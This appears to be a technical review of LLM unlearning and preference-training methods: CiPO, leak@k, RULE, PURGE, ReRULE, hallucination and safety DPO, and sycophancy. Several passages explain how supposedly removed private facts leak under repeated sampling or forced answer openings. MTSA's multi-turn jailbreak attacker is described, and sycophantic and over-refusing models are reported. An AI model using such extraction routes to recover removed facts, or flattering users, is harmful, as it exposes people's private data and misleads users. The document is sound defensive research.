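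The test without SimPO has a similar flaw. At a weight of 0.73, SimPO pushes up the counterfactual's average log-probability with a factor of about 1.5, and the likelihood term adds 1 if it also averages over tokens. Removing SimPO therefore takes away both the rejected outputs and more than half of the push on the counterfactual. A run without rejected outputs but with $\alpha$ raised to about 2.5 would be an easy way to separate the two effects.

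### False answers or refusals

CiPO trains a model to make false statements. Li and colleagues defend this by pointing to the problems with refusals. If a model consistently refuses to discuss certain facts, an outsider can infer that someone had them removed. Refusals also spread to harmless questions, as the retain scores show, and a reasoning trace can contain the fact before the answer declines to give it.

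Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, found that training on counterfactuals has drawbacks of its own. They trained two models to forget 200 real public figures and measured collateral damage as the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
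| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Supervised, refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO, refusals chosen | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DPO, counterfactuals chosen | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| AltPO (counterfactual) | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Supervised, counterfactuals | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Ye and colleagues attribute part of this damage to contradictions between training texts. If one text gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo, their updates conflict. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for nearly half of the pairs of counterfactual texts, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true texts. They report that keeping the false facts consistent reduces the damage but requires more computation. They also found that models trained on false statements invent more facts about unrelated subjects.

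They did not test CiPO. Its retain accuracy held up well, so its retain loss or self-written traces may limit the damage. But CiPO's prompts handle each question separately, and nothing keeps the 20 answers about one author consistent. The Taipei trace alone introduces a genre and two books that other counterfactuals could contradict. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the model invents facts elsewhere.

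Counterfactuals do not fully solve the disclosure problem either. Anyone who knows the truth will notice a confident wrong answer about a well-known person as easily as a refusal. A consistently false answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the true one. The model may also spread false claims about real people.

Refusals may not inevitably damage a model, either. *REDaCT* leaves the weights unchanged and uses a learned input to steer the model towards a refusal only when a detector finds a leak in the trace. The model refused coherently on every forget question, while utility stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.79 before. The private facts remain in the weights, so this method would not protect them if the weights were public. But the results suggest that much of the damage in the CiPO comparison comes from how the baselines were trained to refuse. Where it is acceptable to reveal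 that something was removed, a well-targeted refusal seems the better choice for facts about real people.

### Rejecting outputs that do not leak

CiPO does not check whether an output leaks the private fact, so it rejects good outputs along with bad ones. This problem grows as training succeeds. Once the model answers only a third of the forget questions correctly, most of the rejected final answers no longer contain the fact, although their reasoning traces may. Training then makes the model less likely to produce harmless rewordings of the counterfactual, and possibly honest admissions of ignorance.

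Li and colleagues do not address this directly. Their likelihood term partly remedies it by continuing to raise the probability of the counterfactual's exact text, whatever happens to its rewordings. Rejecting only the leaks would be more precise.

A suitable detector appears feasible. *REDaCT* uses a small classifier trained on sentences labelled by a larger model. The classifier flagged at least one sentence for each of the 400 prompts in the 10% forget set and raised no false alarms on the retain set. A detector inside a training loop would have a harder task because the model would keep changing its wording in response, so the detector would need new labelled examples between rounds.

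### One output per question

All of CiPO's R-TOFU scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. If the counterfactual name is slightly more likely than the true name at the token that decides between them, greedy decoding shows no leak, but users who sample at an ordinary temperature might see the true name almost half the time.

A removed fact can also reappear when the model is run differently. Yoon and colleagues tested models with the reasoning section forced empty or cut to one short phrase. After four epochs of direct-refusal training, a model appeared to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but its answers overlapped heavily with the true ones when it skipped the reasoning. The CiPO experiments don't include a test like this.

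Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning is "not a guarantee" and that leaks may persist under adversarial prompting. Leaks could also appear without an adversary, when the model is sampled repeatedly on an ordinary prompt. A metric such as leak@k, which scores the worst of $k$ sampled answers, would measure how much of CiPO's forgetting survives repeated sampling.

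## Sampling many times to find rare leaks

Suppose a model trained with CiPO or another unlearning method still reveals a private fact in 1% of its sampled answers. A single sample misses the leak 99 times out of 100, and greedy decoding will usually never show it. If each sample leaks with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.01$, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 18% for 20 samples, 72% for 128 and 95% for about 300. Such rare leaks matter even if nobody is attacking the model, since a public service may answer the same question thousands of times.

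A leak can depend on a single token. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained to forget a set of news articles. One question was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, and the answer to be forgotten was £45.50. After writing "£", the model continued with "4" with an average probability of only about 0.18. Once it had written the "4", the average probabilities of the remaining characters were between 0.64 and 0.86. These averages seem to come from only two leaking answers among 500 samples, but they illustrate how a fact can be rare in a model's outputs and still largely intact in its weights.

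### Scoring the worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced leak@k to measure this risk. It is the expected leakage score of the worst of $k$ sampled answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak. Any leak detector can supply the scores.

The simplest estimate draws $k$ answers and takes the highest score, but a single draw is noisy. A better estimate draws $n$ answers, with $n$ larger than $k$, and averages the highest score over every possible subset of $k$. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(n)}$, the estimate that Reisizadeh and colleagues use is equivalent to

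$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{j-1}{k-1}\,s_{(j)}$$

The coefficient of $s_{(j)}$ counts the subsets in which answer $j$ ranks highest, because the other $k-1$ answers must come from the $j-1$ ranked below it.

Suppose five answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and $k = 2$. There are ten pairs. The higher score is 1 in four of them, 0.5 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so leak@2 is $(4 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.59$. Leak@1 is the average score, 0.34.

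When the detector only labels each answer as a leak or not, the estimate depends on the number of leaks. With 200 samples and $k = 128$, it is 0 if no answer leaks, 0.64 if one does and 0.87 if two do. The estimate for a single question is therefore rough, but the average over hundreds of questions is stable. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the whole measurement 25 times for a model with a leak@128 of 0.83 and found a standard deviation of 0.007.

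### From one sample to 128

Their main experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's largest standard forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. They drew 200 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A separate classifier checked whether each answer implied the correct one, since an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

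The table gives leak@k for several methods. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are two other fine-tuning methods for unlearning. The last column is the average share of retain questions answered correctly.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
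| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745, so in 128 tries the model gives the true answer to about 298 of the 400 questions. The ranking of methods can also change with $k$. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single sample, but more often in 128 samples.

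The average leakage rate would not have revealed the problem. For the NPO model, 19.0% of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5% of sampled ones. These rates are close because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The 81% of questions that looked safe under greedy decoding leaked in about one sample out of nine, while the rest leaked in only 62% of samples.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with $k$, even at a temperature of 1. A company could therefore hide many rare leaks by restricting its sampling, but not if the weights were public, because users could then choose their own settings.

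### The retrained model as a yardstick

The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, yet it gives the "forgotten" answer to about 249 of the 400 questions within 128 tries. It must be guessing these answers or inferring them from the questions, unless the classifier is wrong. Some questions, such as those about an author's genre, have few plausible answers, and 128 tries can cover most of those answers.

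For example, one question about the news articles asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. A model retrained without the articles also produced 669 within 64 samples, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to forget, but a model retrained without the data would fail the same test. If unlearning aims to match that retrained model, the relevant figure is the difference between its score and the unlearned model's. For NPO, the difference is 0.037 at $k = 1$ and 0.123 at $k = 128$. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every $k$.

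Matching totals would still not prove that a model has forgotten, because it could remember some facts while avoiding easy guesses about others. The models therefore have to be compared question by question. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. With 128 samples at a temperature of 0.2, the retrained model's worst answer was the wrong name, Amos Golan. The NPO model gave the correct full name, Moshe Ben-David, which it is unlikely to have guessed by luck.

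A score far below the retrained model's can also be a warning sign. If a model avoids the true answer even where an uninformed model would often guess it, the avoidance reveals the answer, just as consistently false answers to yes-or-no questions do. The scores of 0.149 and 0.041 at the bottom of the table could therefore reflect over-suppression as well as forgetting.

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, found this kind of trace in models trained with NPO. They turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, with reworded versions of the true answers, and picked the option to which the model gave the lowest probability. When that probability was very low, the option was often the true answer. NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average. Their own method,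 partial model collapse, showed neither effect.

They also object to using a single retrained model as the standard, because randomness in retraining can produce models with substantially different properties. Retraining several models would give a range instead of a single figure such as 0.622.

Whether a score below that range is a problem depends on the purpose. Scholten and colleagues treat removing information from a model's outputs as a separate goal from imitating a model that never saw it, because a model can also infer unwanted information from other data. Correctly guessing someone's medical condition, for example, may do as much harm as recalling it from training data. Developers may accept some over-suppression for dangerous or highly sensitive facts, but for an ordinary deletion request, the better target is the behaviour of a model retrained without the data.

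### Adding the sampled leaks to the forget set

RULE, short for "robust unlearning under leak@k", is the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. It searches the model's own samples for leaks and trains on whatever it finds. On TOFU, it works as follows:

1. Unlearn once with an ordinary method, using the original forget and retain sets.
2. Sample 20 answers to each of the 400 forget questions, and five to each of the 3,600 retain questions.
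3. Score every answer, and keep those that imply the true one. Add the leaks to the forget set and the correct retain answers to the retain set.
4. Train on the enlarged sets for five epochs.
5. Go back to step 2, for three rounds in total.

With gradient difference as the loss, leak@k stays between 0.001 and 0.041, and the retain score of 0.397 is the best in the table. It is also higher than the score before unlearning, probably because RULE trains the model further on its own correct answers to the retain questions.

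RULE shares the sampling and filtering steps with iterative preference training, but its losses do not use preference pairs. One of these losses, gradient difference, lowers the probability of each leak and separately raises the probability of the retain answers. Lowering the probability of sampled leaks also lowers the total probability of leaking, as the derivation for filtered leaks showed. But RULE pools the leaks from all questions, so it gives more weight to questions that leak often than to those that leak rarely. RULE also works with other losses, including NPO, the closest to the preference loop.

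Like NPO on a fixed forget set, RULE doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Leak@k can't distinguish between the alternatives, since a refusal, an invented name and gibberish all score 0. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, for example, an NPO model scored 0 for leakage in its written answers because it often produced gibberish.

Twenty samples are also too few to find most rare leaks directly. If a question keeps leaking at a rate of 1%, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 samples from the three rounds will contain a leak. Much of the suppression must therefore have spread from the leaks that RULE did find. Taking more samples would be practical for a model this small. In the evaluation, generating 200 answers to each of the 400 questions took ten minutes and scoring them took 30. At that speed, 300 answers per question would take about an hour per round.

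The whole RULE procedure took about two hours on TOFU, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning alone. Generating answers took an hour, training half an hour and scoring 15 minutes.

#### Why the TOFU result may be too favourable

The classifier that selects the leaks for training also calculates the final score. Training could therefore teach the model to state facts in ways that the classifier misses. GPT-4o-mini's judgements closely matched the classifier's for the earlier methods, but those methods did not train against the classifier. Scoring RULE with an independent judge would be a better test.

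RULE also trained on the 400 questions it was tested on. The news experiment is closer to real use because its training questions, which GPT-4o wrote from the articles, did not overlap with the test questions. RULE started from a seven-billion-parameter BLUR-NPO model, drew 50 answers per question and continued training with the NPO loss. Since the true answers were short keywords, the leakage score was the share of their words that appeared in the model's answer.

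| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE with NPO | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but it slightly increased single-sample leakage and reduced the retain score. The gap between 0.68 here and 0.041 on TOFU suggests that suppression learned on one set of questions carries over only partly to new ones, although differences in model, loss and scoring method also contribute to the gap.

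### Training on the cleanest sample

Partial model collapse uses the same kind of samples, but to raise the probability of the model's cleanest answer rather than to lower the probability of leaks. For each forget question, the current model generates $n$ answers. The reward for an answer is one minus its word overlap with the answer the model gave before unlearning. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the highest-scoring answer, with a second loss on the retain set. The method samples again for every batch, so its data are more on-policy than RULE's.

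The name refers to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs loses variety until it gives only a few answers. Here the collapse is deliberate and limited to the forget questions.

A simple calculation shows why it can work. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the answers have the maximum reward, and training reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly. With $n$ samples per question, the fraction after one round is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula that gives the chance of seeing a rare leak at least once in $n$ samples. With five samples per question, clean answers that start at 1% of the total rise to 5% after one round, then to 22%, 72% and 99.8% over the next three. Scholten and colleagues proved that under these ideal conditions the expected reward converges to its maximum, as long as the initial model has some chance of producing an answer with the maximum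 reward.

Real training is slower. The 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5 needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum reward, and even then reached it only in the eighth epoch. Performance on other questions dropped sharply at the collapse and then recovered.

The answer the model collapses to depends on the reward, which measures only how much an answer differs from the old one. The results included invented facts, gibberish and statements such as "The answer is not available". A three-billion-parameter Llama model typically ended up giving empty answers. A better reward could favour refusals, or the developers could supply a chosen answer, as in preference training.

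This reward also moves the model away from the retrained model used for comparison, because a model that never saw an author would still give answers that share many words with the original. An earlier version by Scholten and colleagues, from July 2025, included a theorem that if each round fits a mixture of retain data and the model's own samples, the model's distribution converges to a different end point, the distribution of the retain data. But such a distribution is hard to define for individual questions, so the practical method uses the reward instead.

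Scholten and colleagues tested the result by taking the worst of 100 sampled answers and by forcing the model to continue from "The answer is:". A model trained to say "I don't know" leaked little in ordinary sampling but a lot when the forced opening bypassed its refusal. Partial model collapse performed well in both tests.

They see it as a privacy advantage that training does not need the true answers. The advantage is limited in practice because the reward uses the model's original answer, which usually contains the fact, and the early samples may contain it too.

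The method's leak@128 of 0.149 in the TOFU table is much lower than NPO's, but its retain score is only 0.235. Scholten and colleagues had reported a better trade-off after trying 100 settings for each method, so some of the drop in retain score may come from less suitable settings. On one H200 GPU, their runs took about 20 minutes for the Llama model, 40 for Phi-1.5 and 200 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

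### Scoring a whole group of samples

Reinforcement learning can use both the leaks and the clean answers. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, January 2026) introduces PURGE, which uses GRPO to make a model unlearn real public figures. GPT-4 first extracts names and other terms that describe the person from the model's own answers, and the researchers check the list and keep 50 terms. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of the listed terms, and 0 otherwise.

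GRPO converts each reward $r$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a KL penalty limits the overall change. In a group of eight with one leak, the leak has an advantage of −2.65 and each clean answer has an advantage of 0.38. If all eight answers are clean, or all leak, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL penalty. At a leak rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight.

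Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for the weak signal from rare leaks. With $P$ as the total probability of leaking, the average update in a large group follows

$$-\frac{\nabla P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

At $P = 0.01$, this is about ten times as large as $\nabla P$, the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient, but only a tenth as large as $\nabla \log P$.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model using RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people. Lower scores are better on the first three tests, and higher scores are better on the last, which covers facts about related people.

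| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Questions about related people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

PURGE preserved knowledge about related people better than NPO did, but it removed much less of the target knowledge. Part of this weakness comes from its reward, as the paper acknowledges, because an answer can describe a person clearly without using any of the 50 terms. The paper also proves a bound on leakage, but the version meant to describe real training guarantees only that the model will not end up leaking more than it did at the start.

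According to the paper, PURGE's forget data contain 22 times fewer tokens than NPO's. That count excludes the answers that GRPO generates during training. All the experiments together took about 350 hours on one H200 GPU.

#### Refusing one question and answering the next

Another reinforcement learning method is also called *RULE*, here short for "reinforcement unlearning" (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It rewards the model for refusing questions about the target and for answering questions about similar people normally. It creates the questions about similar people by replacing the target's name, for example changing Stephen King to J.K. Rowling, so that the model learns where to stop refusing.

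Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, because an ordinary model refuses these questions so rarely that almost every sample would get a low reward. The reward for a refusal depends on whether it matches a set of standard phrases and mentions the target's name. A model can therefore score well by learning to recognise the topic and refuse, even if it still knows the fact and could reveal it when prompted another way.

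#### Reusing the difficult samples

On-policy methods usually discard their samples after one update. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Replay What Matters* that this wastes the most informative samples. Late in training, the model handles many questions well and learns almost nothing from new samples for them.

Their method, ReRULE, adds a memory to the refusal-based version of RULE. Early in training, it stores groups of answers whose average reward is below 0.4. Later, it follows each update on fresh samples with a second update on stored groups. These old answers are off-policy, so ReRULE multiplies their gradients by an importance weight, the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. An answer that is now a tenth as likely gets a weight of 0.1, before clipping and rescaling. This reduces the risk of repeatedly training against leaks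 that the model has already become unlikely to produce.

Replay worked best on a Harry Potter benchmark, where it raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2 without changing the forgetting scores. When the memory stored random groups instead of difficult ones, the retain score went back to 46.3. A group where every answer earns zero has no differences to learn from, so the gain must come from groups that mix bad answers with a few better ones.

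On RWKU, replay improved forgetting slightly but made the refusals less natural. On TOFU's smallest forget set, it brought no gain. Both versions had a word overlap of 0.13 with the true answers, compared with 0.41 for a model trained only on the retain set. Because both versions refuse, their answers are easy to tell from those of a model that never saw the authors in the forget set.

Replay adds little training time because it reuses both the answers and their scores. With replay, training on four A800 GPUs took 7.1 hours instead of 6.8 for the Harry Potter benchmark, and 22.3 instead of 21.2 for RWKU. Its clearest benefit was preserving other knowledge. Replay can't reveal a leak that never appeared in the original samples.

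### Searching for prompts that reveal more

Changing the instruction can uncover rare leaks, as can drawing more answers to the same prompt. If a different instruction raises the leak rate from 1% to 20%, the chance of seeing at least one leak in 20 samples rises from 18% to 99%. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) search for such instructions automatically.

In their method, the model generates the forget data itself. A small neural network learns which instructions produce outputs that are relevant to the unwanted behaviour and different from those already collected, and it selects the next instructions to try. Measuring relevance requires a detector, such as a toxicity scorer when the aim is to remove toxic language.

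Xie and colleagues also use an unusual training signal. They first train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the unwanted outputs. They then subtract this adapter from the model's weights, which should move the model away from the behaviour. To repair the damage caused by the subtraction, they add a second adapter trained on retain data. They can repeat these steps, choosing the size of each addition and subtraction by its effect on forgetting and general performance.

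For toxicity, they collected 89,497 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran one round of unlearning. Their main measure, a form of leak@25, takes the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt. On the prompts most likely to provoke toxic text, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.30. Subtracting an adapter trained on outside data lowered it only to 0.45 and harmed general language modelling more. The two methods also differed in their use of a retain adapter, so the self-generated data may not explain the whole gap.

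The search requires generating many outputs before unlearning begins, and the method then keeps reusing them. If unlearning leads the model to leak the same information in new wording, the stored outputs will not contain that wording. For private facts, developers would need to repeat the search after each round, with a detector that recognises the fact however the model phrases it.

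## Use against hallucination, unsafe replies and other unwanted habits

Preference pairs can also train a model out of a habit, such as describing objects that aren't in a picture, helping with dangerous requests or agreeing with whatever the user says. Unlike a private fact, which is unwanted in almost any answer, a habit is wrong only in context. For example, "There is a dog on the sofa" can be correct for one photograph and wrong for another. Developers therefore need prompts that bring out the habit, a detector that checks each answer against its prompt, and chosen answers that correct the fault without teaching the model to avoid the subject.

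Many of the studies below ran a single round, so their rejected answers were fresh only at the start of training.

### False image descriptions

Models that handle both images and text often mention things the image doesn't contain. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to stop this with a single round of training on two LLaVA-1.5 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They sampled the model's own answers to 4,800 prompts with images. GPT-4V then compared each answer with the image and a reference answer, scored every sentence for hallucination, and rewrote the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. The original answer was the rejected one, and the corrected version and the reference answer were both chosen answers.

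Corrections like these are popular, but Yang and colleagues argue that a model learns little from them under plain DPO because it is unlikely to write them itself. If the reference model gives a corrected answer almost no probability, a model that wrote it regularly would incur a very large KL penalty.

DPO's gradient weight causes the same problem. Suppose a corrected description has 100 tokens, and training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely while the rejected description's probability stays the same. The log-probability of the corrected description rises by about 40, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's weight falls to 0.02 and learning from it almost stops. But a correct word that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 now has a probability of 1.5 in 1,000, so the model will still hardly ever write it.

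Yang and colleagues found that DPO left the average log-probability per token almost unchanged on 200 heavily corrected answers. This supports the claim that DPO barely learns such answers, but not their stronger claim that it can never learn them. The stronger claim is strictly true only when an answer's probability is exactly zero, which a softmax never produces.

To fix this, they first run supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers, and then start DPO from the resulting model, which also serves as the reference model. CiPO's warm-up on counterfactuals has a similar purpose. The next table gives results for the 7B and 13B models. The hallucination rates are the percentages of answers on the AMBER and Object HalBench benchmarks that contain at least one false object. Coverage is the percentage of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

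| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 / 31.8 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 51.6 / 51.9 |
| Supervised only | 23.2 / 21.4 | 28.0 / 31.3 | 52.8 / 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 / 27.5 | 23.0 / 32.7 | 48.0 / 50.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 11.6 / 12.8 | 13.0 / 16.3 | 47.9 / 48.3 |

DPO alone still removed about a third of the 7B model's hallucinations on AMBER, although it hardly made the corrections more likely. Much of this gain therefore presumably came from making the model's own errors less likely. An unlikely chosen answer thus weakens the part of the update that raises the chosen answer's probability more than the part that lowers the rejected answer's.

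The full method reduced coverage by about four points, so the models avoided some errors by saying less. On a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the share of the 7B model's "yes" answers that were right rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but it said "yes" less often. Yang and colleagues describe overall accuracy as unchanged, although it fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

Training a model against one unwanted habit can create another. The full loss includes a term that makes a correct answer more likely with the intact image than with a partly masked one. Without this term, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions ended in endless repetition. With it, 0.6% did.

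#### Choosing the model's own clean answers

Using a model's own correct answers also avoids the problem, because the model is already likely to produce them. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this iteratively. In each round, the current model gives several answers to each prompt from public image datasets. A trained classifier, which is also given the dataset's correct answer, estimates the probability that each answer contains a hallucination. Answers above 0.5 count as hallucinated. The answer with the lowest probability below that threshold becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the highest probability becomes the rejected one. The rounds repeat until the model stops improving.

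The threshold matters because earlier on-policy methods only ranked the samples. If every sample contains a false object, the top-ranked one does too, and training reinforces the error. Yu and colleagues drop such prompts, along with those where no sample contains a false object.

For the 7B LLaVA model, they report relative reductions in the hallucination rate of 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and an average of 79.5% on Object HalBench. Yang and colleagues' figures for the same model correspond to reductions of about 26% and 75%, though the two groups may have run the tests slightly differently.

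Dropping prompts without a clean sample excludes the cases where the model does worst. If the model describes an image correctly 5% of the time, ten samples will include a correct description only about 40% of the time. If it never describes the image correctly, the loop has no correct sample to train on. An outside corrector could still supply the right answer, as a fixed counterfactual does in unlearning.

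*Self-injection* is a third option. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the latest version of the model describes an image, then deliberately adds false objects to its description. The original becomes the chosen answer and the altered version the rejected one, and each round uses new pairs. This method needs no detector, but any hallucination already in the original ends up in the chosen answer. The added errors may also differ from those the model makes by accident, an objection Yang and colleagues raise against injected errors in general.

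### Unsafe replies

Datasets of harmful requests make it easy to elicit unsafe replies, which safety classifiers can flag. It is harder to decide what to use as the chosen answer. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources in single-round experiments on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one recipe, the model wrote several replies, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In others, the rejected reply still came from the model, but the chosen one came from a person, GPT-4o or a larger open model.

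The tests used 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst score on a five-point scale. Models trained only on their own replies had the lowest attack success rates. Direct pairing with a stronger model's replies gave the worst results, even though the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily the two replies in each pair can be told apart. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's replies from the model's own by a wide margin, so DPO can lower its loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning which requests are dangerous. The choice of source made little difference on general tests, where each of the three models in the main results had average scores within two points of each other across recipes.

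The recipes also differed in how they chose the rejected reply. Direct pairing always used the model's own reply, whether or not it was unsafe, whereas the self-generated recipe used a reward model to sort good replies from bad. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because when the same kind of sorting was applied to replies pooled from six or eleven models, the results were better than with direct pairing but still worse than with the model's own replies.

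The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports a similar finding from one stage of DPO. The rejected answer was the supervised model's own reply to an unsafe request. The model refused too often and lost other abilities when people wrote the refusals used as chosen answers. Neither problem appeared when the developers instead used a system prompt to make the model write the refusals.

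#### Stock refusals

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why foreign refusals do damage. One Llama 3 chat model began half of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". Such stock phrases are unlikely under a model without safety training and hardly depend on the request. On four harmful prompts, a fixed refusal produced a gradient eight times as large as that from a natural reply that explained the danger. This comparison does not separate the effects of length, relevance to the prompt and likelihood.

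They also tested a single round of DPO on three instruction-following models, using 10,000 prompts. Each model wrote 50 replies per prompt, and separate models scored the replies for helpfulness and harm. The chosen answer had to be safe and score well on both. The rejected answer was the most harmful reply. They dropped the prompt if no reply was safe, and used an unhelpful reply as the rejected answer if none was harmful.

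The baseline used the dataset's existing pairs. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to 520 test requests, first after DPO and then after further supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

| Model | After DPO, dataset pairs | After DPO, own replies | After further training, dataset pairs | After further training, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
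| Alpaca | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

Training on their own replies helped Alpaca and Vicuna, but for Mistral the difference was less than one reply in 520. The Alpaca gain is hard to attribute to on-policy data alone, because an Alpaca model had also written the dataset's pairs. Much of the gain may come from choosing the best and worst of 50 replies. On ordinary instructions, word overlap with the reference answers was one to two points below the baseline.

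Further training undid most of the safety gain in Mistral and Vicuna, whichever preference pairs they had learned from. Using replies drawn from the model's own distribution made the gain last better, but only by two to four points. Some of a removed habit will probably return if a developer later fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

#### Several rounds against new attacks

Models can learn to refuse the harmful requests in a fixed set and still comply when a user rephrases them or leads up to them gradually. *MTSA* (2025) therefore updates the prompts as well as the replies. A second language model plays the attacker in multi-turn conversations. In each round, the attacker learns to write more effective and more varied attacks, and the target model learns from its own failures. In the first round, the chosen answers are improved versions of the harmful replies, produced with a safety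 prompt. In later rounds, the target model replies safely often enough that the chosen answers can come from its own samples.

The same idea could help in unlearning, where most methods reuse the same questions. Once a question stops producing leaks, it provides no more rejected answers, even if another question would still reveal the fact.

*DREAM* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images, also resamples after every round. It uses the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring reply as the rejected one. It draws new pairs because the gap in quality between the best and worst samples can change as the model improves.

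Repeated rounds do not always work. The small Brazilian model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* refused none of 16 new harmful requests after two rounds of DPO. This may be because refusals were too unlikely before training, as the corrected image descriptions were.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users or approves of what they have done when it shouldn't. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses prompts that describe something a user has done and examines whether the reply endorses it. In the paper's single-round DPO baseline, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote ten replies per prompt. A GPT-5-mini judge labelled whether each of these, and a human reply, endorsed the action. Preferences inferred from the human replies then determined the training pairs.

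The reward margin and training accuracy showed that the model was learning the training pairs, but on one of the two test sets it endorsed users' actions about as often as before. It was endorsing different people, though, which a count of endorsements alone would have missed. Agreement between its old and new labels was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

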